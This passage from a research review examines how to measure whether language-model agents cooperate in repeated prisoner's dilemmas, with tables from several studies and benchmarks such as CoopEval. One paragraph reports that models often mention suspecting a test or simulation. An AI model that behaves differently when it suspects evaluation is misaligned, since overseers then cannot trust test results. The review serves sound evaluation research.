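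With α = 0.5, cooperation is risk dominant in all six games of the running example. The agent could cooperate in all of them and seem to ignore the incentives, yet it would stop cooperating in the games with R = 32 if δ fell to 0.25. A caring agent can therefore respond to incentives as closely as a selfish one, but with a different threshold. To detect this sensitivity, researchers need games with δ well below 0.5, including single-round games.

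Single rounds are also useful because the agent can be told its partner's move in advance, so its choice doesn't depend on δ or on what it expects the partner to do. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the agent prefers to defect when α is below (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.9 with R = 32, 0.36 with R = 40 and 0.06 with R = 48. An agent that cooperates at R = 40 and defects at R = 32 has an α between 0.36 and 0.9, if a fixed α describes it at all.

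Against a partner who is certain to defect, cooperating loses the agent 13 points and gives the partner 25, so it is worthwhile if α is above 0.52. An agent this generous would not carry out Grim's punishment, so the formula above no longer applies to it. The partner can still punish it by defecting while it cooperates, which gives a threshold of (18 − 20α)/(38 − 38α). Oddly, the two tests together imply that when R = 32, an agent with α = 0.7 should cooperate with a sure defector and defect on a sure cooperator. An agent that does the reverse is returning favors, and no fixed weight on the partner's points explains its choices.

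Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, suggests that models that cooperate in the last round of a game with a known length may value cooperation in itself, or may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. But defecting in the last round doesn't require backward reasoning. An agent only has to notice that no round follows and that defecting earns more. With his payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that has noticed this will still gain by defecting on a cooperator unless its α is above two thirds. Last-round cooperation is therefore weak evidence of a preference until someone checks that the agent understood its position, and quite strong evidence if it did.

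### Other explanations for flat cooperation

An agent may cooperate at the same high rate in every game because it ignores δ. Researchers can test this directly with Duffy and colleagues' design, in which the player knows that its partner is using Grim. If they also instruct the agent to earn as many points as it can for itself, and it still cooperates at δ = 0.1, far below the threshold in that experiment, it is not using δ properly. Asking it how many rounds it expects can show whether it misunderstood the continuation rule or failed to apply it. Human players are a useful comparison because hardly any of the students in the experiment played perfectly.

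**Misread payoffs** would have a similar effect. Researchers can ask the agent what each combination of moves would earn, and they can swap the order and labels of the options to see whether its choices depend on the payoffs or on how the options are presented. They can also make the temptation to defect very large. In a single round with R = 32 and T = 500, an agent that cooperates with a sure cooperator gives up 468 points to save its partner 20. Concern for the partner's points could explain this only if α were above 23. Misreading, or a rule against ever defecting, would be a more plausible explanation.

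A language model may also have **memorized a habit**, such as Tit-for-Tat, from the many texts about this game. Unfamiliar payoffs, neutral labels and a different story make the game harder to recognize. Another control is a partner whose moves are fixed in advance. Copying such a partner's last move cannot influence its next one, so an agent that still does it is following a habit or a norm of reciprocity. Researchers should test several wordings on each model separately. The *Auditing* paper found that rewording the instructions for a bluffing game raised one model's bluffing rate about eightfold and left another's unchanged.

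An agent may **expect its partner to reason as it does**, especially if the partner is a copy. Perrault and Wilder point out that theories of rational choice disagree about when an agent should cooperate with its copies. Under one of them, evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Let m be the probability that the two choices match. In a single round, cooperating is then expected to earn mR + (1 − m)S and defecting mP + (1 − m)T, so cooperation is better if

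m > (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)].

The minimum probability of a match is 84% with R = 32, 72% with R = 40 and 62% with R = 48. A completely selfish agent that was 90% sure of a match would therefore cooperate in all three games, even with no chance of another round. If it were 75% sure, it would cooperate only at the two higher values of R, and would seem to be responding to incentives in the ordinary way.

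Telling the agent that its partner is a different system is an imperfect control, because this may change how it expects the partner to behave and how much it cares about the partner. Perrault and Wilder discuss two ways of varying the partner's description. If the new description should change how useful cooperation is, but the agent behaves as before, that is evidence against instrumental reasons for its behavior. If the new description should not change how useful cooperation is, but the agent behaves differently anyway, that is evidence of a terminal preference. In both cases, the opposite result is inconclusive. A simpler solution is to let the agent see its partner's move before choosing, since its own choice then gives it no new evidence about that move.

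Finally, the agent may be pursuing **a goal that nobody stated**. Students in experiments earn money for their points, but Perrault and Wilder note that it is unclear what goals AI models have, so the calculated thresholds may not apply to them. A model might assume that a helpful assistant should maximize the two players' total, in which case cooperation is right in every game where 2R > T + S. Researchers can test this by telling the agent to maximize its own points, telling it to maximize the total, or giving it no goal. If the agent defects below the threshold when told to maximize its own points but cooperates there when given no goal, it can evidently do the calculation, so its cooperation must come from its values or its interpretation of the task.

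Those last two possibilities are hard to separate. Perrault and Wilder tried rewards other than points by letting models give up tasks they tended to choose so that another model could have them. Tasks are less useful than credits for pursuing other goals, so giving them up in a single interaction is better evidence of a terminal preference. They also found that a task's framing and the role it suggests can greatly change current models' behavior, so generalizing from one setting to another is risky.

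Models may also detect that they are being tested. The share of responses that mentioned a test or simulation ranged from almost none to 46%, depending on the model and the setting. Perrault and Wilder treat these figures as minimums, because many responses did not mention a test even when the instructions had announced one. They also warn against dismissing a model's behavior as unreal just because it is based on an inference about what people expect. Models make such inferences all the time, including when their actions have real effects.

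### Defection where cooperation is an equilibrium

An agent that defects above the equilibrium threshold may still fully understand the game, because the right choice depends on the partner. With R = 40 and δ = 0.5, 54% of Dal Bó and Fréchette's students cooperated in the first round of their first supergame, below the SizeBAD of 72%. A selfish agent that expected to meet such a student should therefore defect, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. For this reason, a test should measure the rise in cooperation up to games where cooperation is risk dominant, preferably by a wide margin.

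Even there, defection can be sensible. An agent may have good reason to think its partner is unusually suspicious, or may have found that the partner tolerates defection. Groups of Q-learners can end up defecting in a risk-dominant game because none of them gains by changing alone.

Some defection comes from a lack of foresight. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) compares two kinds of agent. The first kind predicts its partner's next move and picks the best reply to that move alone. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, such agents eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. The second kind infers the partner's whole strategy and compares plans for the rest of the game. These agents eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which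 can be cooperative but can also be mutual defection.

A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one may therefore both defect against an unknown partner, but they would act differently against a partner they know plays Grim. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the short-sighted agent predicts that the partner will cooperate in the next round and defects, to earn 50 points instead of 40 in that round. The far-sighted agent sees that cooperating would earn 160 points over the whole supergame and defecting 125, so it cooperates. If an agent knows what its partner will do and has been told to maximize its own points, but still defects here, the most likely explanation is a lack of competence.

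### Choosing the human comparison

Human cooperation rates depend so much on experience that comparing an AI agent with new players or with experienced ones can lead to opposite conclusions. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, the gap in cooperation rates between games where cooperation is an equilibrium and games where it is not grew from 17 percentage points in the first supergame to 36 in the fifteenth. Most tests of AI agents start each supergame with no record of earlier ones, so the agent can't learn from previous partners, and people's first supergame is the fairer comparison. An agent that cooperated 35% of the time when cooperation is not an equilibrium and 55% when it is would have a gap of 20 points, which is slightly larger than people's gap in their first supergame but much smaller than their gap in the fifteenth.

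The comparison is still inexact, since a language model may have been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, and even about these experiments. Researchers could give an agent a record of 14 supergames it had already played, then compare its play in the fifteenth with people's. This would show whether the agent adjusts to experience as people do.

Experienced players have had time to learn what pays, so their behavior is a reasonable standard for judging competence, though a poor one for judging preferences. Kölle and colleagues' results suggest that many people who stop cooperating in mixed groups would have continued among cooperative partners, so a late cooperation rate of 17% does not mean that only 17% of people value cooperation.

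Matching the games is as important as matching experience. The pooled first-supergame rate of 34% where cooperation is not an equilibrium comes mostly from one-shot games, so it is not an ideal comparison for an agent that plays repeated games at a low δ. For the running example, the first-supergame rates of the six separate games are better, though each comes from only about 45 people. Changing partners every round also makes a game one-shot. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compare the rates of several models in such games, all above 80%, with a human average of 28.5% over 100 rounds. They also measured cooperation in blocks of ten rounds, which is more useful because the models' early rounds can be compared with people's early rounds.

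A 34% cooperation rate also means something different for one model than for a group of people. A model that cooperates in 34 of 100 runs is choosing inconsistently or at random. If 34 of 100 people cooperate, those 34 may be people who consistently cooperate, and the other 66 people who consistently defect. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's rate, but they still sample only one model.

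### Cooperation scores and general capability

If a test reports only an average cooperation rate, more capable agents may score higher or lower simply because they understand the games better. For example, two agents might both care only about their own points. The weaker one often miscalculates and cooperates 35%, 35% and 45% of the time in the three classes of game, while the stronger one cooperates 5%, 15% and 85% of the time. The weaker agent would look much more cooperative in a test of one-shot games, and the stronger one would in a test of long games with high rewards. Their averages over the three classes are nearly the same, at 38% and 35%. The difference in competence is visible in how much each agent's rate rises from the first class to the third, which is 10 percentage points for the weaker agent and 80 for the stronger one.

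Duffy and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that the two traits can be separated in people. A factor analysis of how the students played against the Grim robot separated a bias toward cooperation or defection, which explained 69% of the variation, from a tendency to choose well, which explained 28%. Scores on the cognitive reflection test were weakly related to choosing well and unrelated to the bias. Choosing well had more than twice as large an effect on earnings as the bias did.

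Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to make the same separation. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as risk aversion. More capability always helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. In their model, an agent with propensity θ is likely to succeed at a task only if θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Apart from a scaling factor, the probability of success is

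s(a(θ − *l*)) × s(a(*u* − θ)),

where s is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. They use easy questions, so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a bias than a lack of ability. Propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

Repeated games could serve as questions of this kind if the agent's stated goal is to maximize its own points and it knows its partner plays Grim. Below the threshold the right choice is to defect, so an agent fails if it is too inclined to cooperate. Above the threshold the right choice is to cooperate, so it fails if it is not inclined enough. Failures on only one side would indicate a bias. No value of θ would fit an agent that cooperated below the threshold and defected above it. The most likely explanation would be that it could not do the calculation.

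*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, each on a scale from −3 to +3. Cooperativeness is scored separately from altruism and competitiveness, so an agent can be both highly cooperative and highly competitive. An agent at 0 on the cooperativeness scale, called a "Strategic Collaborator", cooperates only when joint work raises expected value, which corresponds to the low-then-high pattern. An agent at +1 accepts small losses to accommodate a partner, and one at +3 cooperates almost regardless of the consequences.

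The battery can't replace the repeated games. Its questions state a goal, so they measure whether a bias overrides an instruction, and an agent might follow the instruction perfectly but behave differently when given no goal. The questions also describe a single choice, with no partner who responds over many rounds. So far Romero and colleagues have checked only the consistency of the materials, not whether the scale predicts how an agent will behave. One language model wrote the questions. A second, which wasn't shown the intended range of propensities, identified it exactly for 62% of the cooperativeness questions and to within one level for 97%.

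Looking at the level and the rise separately reduces the influence of general capability but does not remove it. The weaker agent in the example has a level of 35% only because it makes mistakes. A more capable version would make fewer mistakes and so cooperate less, which would make it seem less kind. Affonso's results suggest that capability is not the main source of the differences between current models. The 25 models he tested had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. However, those rates are not broken down by the three classes of game. Comparisons of level are safest between agents that do about equally well against a known Grim partner when told to maximize their own points.

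## Language models in games with different incentives

Many experiments with language models use one payoff matrix and one rule for ending the game, so they measure how much the models cooperate but not how much cooperation rises when the incentives favor it more. The studies below varied the payoffs, the continuation probability δ or the length of the game. Most do not report how their games compare with the thresholds δSPE and δRD, but both thresholds can be calculated from the payoffs.

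### GPT-3.5 in twelve games

The 2023 version of *Algorithmic Cooperation* is the oldest of these studies and covers the most games. Kasberger and colleagues had pairs of GPT-3.5 agents play the same twelve games they had given to Q-learners. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in one of the games, is an equilibrium but not risk dominant in two, and is risk dominant in nine.

Each game had 250 conversations between two agents. The instructions used neutral wording, gave the payoffs and δ, and told each agent to maximize its total payoff. The agents had to answer control questions correctly before playing, and they were reminded of the goal and δ every round. They were told that the ending was random, but all conversations stopped after ten rounds because longer ones might have exceeded what the model could handle.

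The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves, calculated from the human rates and the gaps between people and GPT-3.5 that the paper reports.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 81 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, people cooperated 8% of the time and GPT-3.5 cooperated 76% of the time. GPT-3.5 averaged 79% over the nine risk-dominant games, only 3 percentage points higher.

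The agents had a stated goal, had passed a test on the rules and saw δ in every round, so several explanations for flat cooperation are hard to maintain. An agent that wants as many points as possible and still cooperates three quarters of the time with R = 32 and δ = 0.5 is not using the payoffs and δ. Its high level of cooperation is therefore little evidence of what it would value if it understood the game. The estimated strategies also hardly changed with the incentives. Always Defect had a share of 4% to 8% in every game, and most of the rest went to Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

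Other early models made cruder mistakes. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Meta's Llama-2 played 100 rounds against a partner who always defected. After round 50, Llama-2 began to cooperate unconditionally.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Elif Akata and colleagues, contains only a partial test of δ. In the main experiments, pairs of models played for ten rounds, so δ played no part. GPT-4 behaved much like a Grim player, refusing to cooperate again after a single defection. Pal and colleagues report that in a supplementary check in the paper, GPT-4 was told the probability that the game would end after each round, and it defected in every round even when that probability was very small. Such a small probability means a very long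 game, where cooperation is risk dominant under almost any payoffs, so GPT-4 was reacting to the mention of an ending and not to its probability. Later models did not react this way when Pal and colleagues gave them similar information.

### The 2005 experiment with models as players

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed endings with six language models. They used his matrix PD1, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.54 (δSPE) and is risk dominant above 0.67 (δRD). Cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium at δ = 0 or δ = 0.5, and is risk dominant at δ = 0.75. They tested no game in which cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant.

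The models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek. o1, R1 and Claude 3.7 reason at length before they answer. Each session had 24 agents, four per model, and each agent played up to four supergames per treatment, with a new partner in each. The prompts closely followed the original instructions and told each model that it was an undergraduate in Los Angeles who would receive a dollar for every 200 points.

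| Cooperation (%) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random ending** | | | | | | |
| δ = 0 | 31 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 0 | 63 |
| δ = 0.5 | 48 | 23 | 100 | 9 | 2 | 65 |
| δ = 0.75 | 37 | 14 | 99 | 4 | 1 | 66 |
| **Fixed ending** | | | | | | |
| One round | 22 | 13 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Two rounds | 38 | 25 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 38 |
| Four rounds | 47 | 21 | 31 | 3 | 2 | 41 |

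No model cooperated clearly more at δ = 0.75 than at both lower values. The two Claude models were cooperative throughout, and o1 and R1 hardly ever cooperated. Cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rose and then fell as δ increased, but these changes could be due to chance because the samples are small, with 32 choices per model in the one-round games.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models, like people, cooperate more when the number of rounds is not fixed, but the wording of the random-ending sessions can account for the whole effect among the models. A game with a random ending and δ = 0 always ends after one round, so it is the same game as one with a fixed length of one round. People cooperated 9% of the time in the first and 10% in the second, while the models cooperated 33% and 16% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the rates were 100% and 38%. When the expected length was four rounds,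 a random ending raised cooperation by 16 percentage points among people and 14 among the models, which is less than the models' 17-point gap in the one-round games. Zheng and colleagues suspect that phrases about the future encouraged the models to cooperate.

The comparison with people needs two corrections. Zheng and colleagues compare the models' average cooperation rates of 33%, 38% and 38% at the three values of δ with human rates of 9%, 27% and 38%. The human rates combine both of Dal Bó's matrices, while the models played only PD1. In PD1 alone, people cooperated in about 13%, 17% and 36% of choices, so their cooperation rose more sharply when δ crossed the threshold. The human rates also leave out people's first few supergames. Beginners cooperated 26% of the time at δ = 0, and compared with that, the models' 33% no longer looks extraordinary. The models' rise of 5 points is still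 smaller than the beginners' rise of 14.

It is hard to say whether o1 and R1 were wrong to defect at δ = 0.75. SizeBAD is 0.31 in that game, so cooperating is worthwhile for a player who thinks at least a third of partners will reciprocate. But one partner in six was Claude 3.5, which cooperated almost regardless of what happened, and defecting on such a partner earns 100 points a round instead of 65. Defecting may therefore have been the better choice against this population, even if the two models knew nothing about it.

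Separate evidence suggests that R1 was poor at predicting opponents. Zheng and colleagues also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against two programs that followed a simple rule about 80% of the time. People beat both programs. The models on average beat one and lost to the other, which won 20 more rounds than R1 did over 50 rounds. A player can recognize that defection dominates in a single round without predicting what the opponent will do, but deciding whether to cooperate in a repeated game usually requires such a prediction.

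### Asking models for their strategies

Pal and colleagues asked five models what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times per question. This meant they did not have to infer strategies from a record of play. In the prompts, they called the moves L and R, described the partner only as "another agent", said that the interaction would last "several rounds" and told the models not to give any explanation. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so g = 1, ℓ = 0.5, δSPE = 0.5 and δRD = 0.6.

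This table shows how often each model cooperated, in percent, before Pal and colleagues changed anything.

| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
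| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4o's answers amount to the strategy Grim, and Claude's amount to Forgiver, which defects only in the round after a partner has exploited it. All five models usually punished a partner who defected on them, so none cooperated unconditionally.

Forgiver is slightly too forgiving to be an equilibrium strategy. A partner who always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so constant defection earns more whenever the game might end. The expected totals are 301 points for defecting and 300 for cooperating at δ = 0.99, and 7.3 and 6 at δ = 0.5. Claude's strategy still finished first in 12 of 15 simulated tournaments against the other models' strategies, because they seldom exploited it.

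The answers also depend on how much history a prompt includes. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of only the last one, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. A model that sees the full record may therefore play differently from how it answers when shown a single round.

### What happened when the stopping probability changed

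Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round, set at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, which correspond to a δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The first three make cooperation risk dominant by a wide margin. The last is exactly δSPE, so cooperation can be an equilibrium at all four values. In a separate treatment, they tested a game where cooperation is not an equilibrium by telling the models that they would choose once and have no further interaction.

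| First-round cooperation (%) | Single round | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 20 or 46 | 60 or 50 | 90 or 74 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For Gemini the paper contains two sets of figures that disagree, but its cooperation falls steadily in both.

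Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 distinguished repeated games from single-round games, but did not account for how long the repeated games were likely to last. Their cooperation rose from 0% in the single round to 100% at δ = 0.8, which is consistent with competent play. But all three also opened with cooperation almost every time at δ = 0.5, where δ equals δSPE, so SizeBAD is 1 and a self-interested player with any doubt about the partner should defect. A test that only compares one-shot games with long ones cannot detect this failure.

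Gemini was the only model whose opening moves changed gradually with the incentives, as human averages do. GPT-5 also responded to the incentives, but in later rounds. As δ fell from 0.99 to 0.5, its rate of cooperation fell from 86% to 18% after it had exploited a partner, and from 100% to 64% after mutual defection. Becoming less forgiving makes sense when δ is low, because milder punishments need a higher δ to deter defection. But neither model's strategy was an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values of δ.

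Claude gave the same answers at all four stopping probabilities. Llama's answers were also almost identical across the four, but they amounted to Grim, whereas Llama had been much more forgiving when the prompt mentioned no probability. GPT-4o played pure Grim when no probability was mentioned and became more willing to resume cooperation after mutual defection when one was. For Llama and GPT-4o, as for GPT-4 earlier, mentioning that the game could end changed play more than the size of the probability did.

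Llama also cooperated in all 50 single-round trials, which fits the pattern of high cooperation throughout. It may have given weight to the partner's points or failed to account for the game having no second round. Its opening moves may also reflect a tendency to pick L, which was listed first and always stood for cooperation. That tendency does not explain the opening moves of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which always chose R in the single round.

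### Changing the payoffs

In another set of trials, mutual cooperation earned 10 points, mutual defection x, defecting on a cooperator 10 + x and cooperating with a defector 0, with x running from 0 to 10. Here g and ℓ both equal x/(10 − x), so the thresholds are

δSPE = x/10 and δRD = 2x/(10 + x).

The prompts gave no δ, only "several rounds", so the class of each game depends on how long a model expected to play. At x = 5, cooperation is an equilibrium if the expected length is at least two rounds and risk dominant if it is at least three. At x = 9, these minimums are 10 and 19 rounds.

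Gemini cooperated in the first round in 100% of trials at x = 0, 56% at x = 7 and 10% at x = 9. The other four models did so in at least 96% of trials at every x up to 9. They may have ignored the payoffs, or they may have expected a very long game, in which cooperation is worth trying at any x below 10.

The trials at x = 10 help to separate the two. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both earn 10 points, and a player who cooperates hands 10 of their own points to the partner. Establishing cooperation therefore gains neither player anything, however long the game lasts, and does not raise their total. GPT-5's opening cooperation dropped from 96% at x = 9 to 16% at x = 10, so it had apparently been cooperating because there was something to gain. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time. A fixed concern for the partner could explain that only if they valued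 the partner's points at least as much as their own, and an agent with that concern would not punish defection as Claude and GPT-4o did. A habit of opening with cooperation fits their answers better.

GPT-5 also adjusted its later moves. Its cooperation rate after mutual defection fell from 98% at x = 1 to 48% at x = 9, though not at every step. Llama's cooperation rate after defection rose and fell with no clear trend.

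### A known tenth round

In their last comparison, Pal and colleagues had the models play each other and copies of themselves, and let them see the full history of the game. When the prompt said the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 behaved differently. In all five of its games, it cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

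The other four models could also have earned more by defecting in the last round. Three of them, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, had defected in all or most of the single-round trials, where there are also no later rounds to consider. They may have overlooked that round 10 was the last, or they may have been reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation. Each pair of models met only once in each version, but the results were so uniform that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

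GPT-5 did not extend backward induction to earlier rounds. This may not be a mistake, because the other four models retaliated but did not defect first, and defecting only at the end earns the most against such partners.

### One added sentence

The level of cooperation was very easy to change. Pal and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a sentence added to the prompt. These are the rates of first-round cooperation, in percent.

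| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximize own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Think about winning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Get more points than the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Exploit the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| Maximize points but mind the other's welfare | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

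The second row is the most informative. Telling a model to maximize its own points did not change the rules, because the original prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points. But with this instruction, three models went from nearly full cooperation to none. They may have been cooperating for reasons other than self-interest, and stopped when the instruction ruled those reasons out.

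The later moves of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o suggest instead that they treated "maximize your own points" as "be selfish now". Under the same instruction, Claude defected every time after a round of mutual cooperation, and Gemini and GPT-4o did so in at least 70% of trials, even though more rounds were to come. Against Grim, defecting throughout earns less than cooperating throughout in games of three or more rounds. GPT-5 and Llama continued to cooperate and to punish, which is a better way to earn points from a partner who reciprocates. GPT-5 also distinguished between earning many points and earning more than the partner. The second goal favors constant defection, because no player can finish ahead of a partner by cooperating.

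Earlier work had found similar effects. Phelps and Russell, whose experiment Pal and colleagues describe, gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a ruthless trader or a community organizer. The model cooperated most in altruistic roles and least in competitive ones. In the altruistic and cooperative roles, its choices also responded to its partner's behavior. Huynh and colleagues found that the strategies models appeared to use differed between English and Vietnamese prompts. A cooperation rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's preferences, even if the model makes the same choice in hundreds of trials.

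### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, all instructed to maximize their own points. The benchmark compares several ways of making cooperation worthwhile, including repetition, across four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so g = ℓ = 1, δSPE is 0.5 and δRD is 0.67. The models played the game either once, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, or repeatedly with δ = 0.8, where cooperation is risk dominant and SizeBAD is 0.25.

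The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Each played every other model and itself three times. In the repeated game, the models saw the previous three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues ran 15 rounds each time and weighted each round by the chance that a game with a random ending would have reached it.

The cooperation rate can be calculated from the reported payoffs. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so each cooperative move adds 1 point to the total, and the average payoff equals 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The six models together averaged 1.10 in the single round, which means about 10% cooperation, most of it from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half of the time. In the repeated game they averaged 1.77, which means 77% cooperation, a rise of 67 percentage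 points.

Since the goal was explicit, this behavior is evidence that the models can pursue it competently, but it tells us little about their preferences. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. Maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium were the most common reasons, in the repeated games as well. In the single-round dilemmas, almost no responses appealed to trust or the common good. These reasons match the models' choices, though they may not have caused them.

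Cooperation in the repeated game was also profitable in this population. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually moving to the models that earned most. The average payoff fell to 1.00 in the single-round game, the payoff when every model defects, and rose to 1.98 in the repeated game.

The study also varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 and found that this had little effect on cooperation in the repeated game. At δ = 0.7 the average payoff was 1.86, or 86% cooperation, slightly more than at 0.8. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to Pal and colleagues' finding, but their own result is less informative because cooperation is risk dominant at every δ from 0.7 to 0.9, with SizeBAD falling from 0.43 to 0.11. A self-interested player who expects most partners to reciprocate should cooperate at all of these values. Testing whether the models use δ or respond only to the fact that the game repeats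 would require values below 0.5.

The instruction to maximize its own points stopped GPT-4o from cooperating in Pal and colleagues' trials but not in CoopEval. GPT-4o averaged 1.75 points a round in CoopEval, whereas a model that always defected against retaliating partners would have averaged about 1.4. CoopEval let GPT-4o reason before answering, while Pal and colleagues required a single letter. CoopEval also stated the chance of another round. Either difference could explain why GPT-4o played differently in the two studies.

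### Doubt about the partner

Two other games in CoopEval bear on strategic uncertainty. One is a public goods game for three players, in which each contribution costs 1 point and returns half a point to everyone. On the normalized scale, it has the same g, ℓ and δSPE as the prisoner's dilemma. But a player now has to count on two partners. With Boczoń and colleagues' formula for independent choices, SizeBAD at δ = 0.8 is

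[(1 − 0.8)/0.8]^(1/2) = 0.5,

twice its value for two players. The average payoff was 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 1.5, which works out at 33% cooperation, compared with 77% for pairs.

The models cooperated less in the three-player public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. People also cooperate less in larger groups, and the equilibrium threshold cannot explain the models' drop. The three-player game may also be harder for the models. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is easier because it is simple and common in training data. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game, before they had seen any other player defect.

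The other case is a single-round stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the only reason to avoid it is doubt about the partner. The average payoff was 3.7, compared with 5 for full cooperation. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium. With repetition, the average rose to 4.8. Since defecting against a cooperating partner gains nothing in this game, temptation can't explain GPT-5.2's caution. A low cooperation rate in a repeated dilemma could therefore partly reflect the same caution rather than indifference to cooperation.

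Changing partners reduced cooperation sharply. When the models met a new partner in each round of the prisoner's dilemma but could see that partner's record, they cooperated about 41% of the time. When they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners, the rate fell to 36%, even though that information makes a fully credible system of punishment possible. In these games the models cooperated more when δ was lower, although a lower δ weakens the incentive to cooperate. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet, so they were not rewarding good reputations.

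### GPT-5.2 with human partners

In Anwar and Georgalos's October 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation against people. The experiment used a single game, in which cooperation was risk-dominant. Its payoffs give g = 0.54 and ℓ = 1.31, so δRD is 0.65, below the δ of 0.8, and SizeBAD is 0.27. Even without communication, roughly 60% of the people used a strategy other than always defect. If they reciprocated, their share was more than twice the 27% that a self-interested player needs to justify opening with cooperation.

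A selfish agent and a caring agent would therefore both have been friendly in that experiment, as GPT-5.2 was. In CoopEval, the same model almost always defected in single-round dilemmas when told to maximize its own points, so the selfish explanation is at least possible. But the prompts and partners differed between the two studies, and nobody has tested GPT-5.2 with people in a game where a selfish player would do better by defecting.

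### Where the tested games lie

The table places the studies in the three classes of game.

| Study | δSPE | δRD | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium, not risk dominant | An equilibrium and risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasberger and colleagues (GPT-3.5) | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.82 | one game, δ = 0.5 | two games, δ = 0.5 and 0.75 | nine games, δ = 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.67 | δ = 0 and 0.5 | none | δ = 0.75 |
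| Pal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.60 | single round | δ = 0.5, exactly at δSPE | δ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.67 | single round | none | δ = 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 0.35 | 0.65 | none | none | δ = 0.8 |

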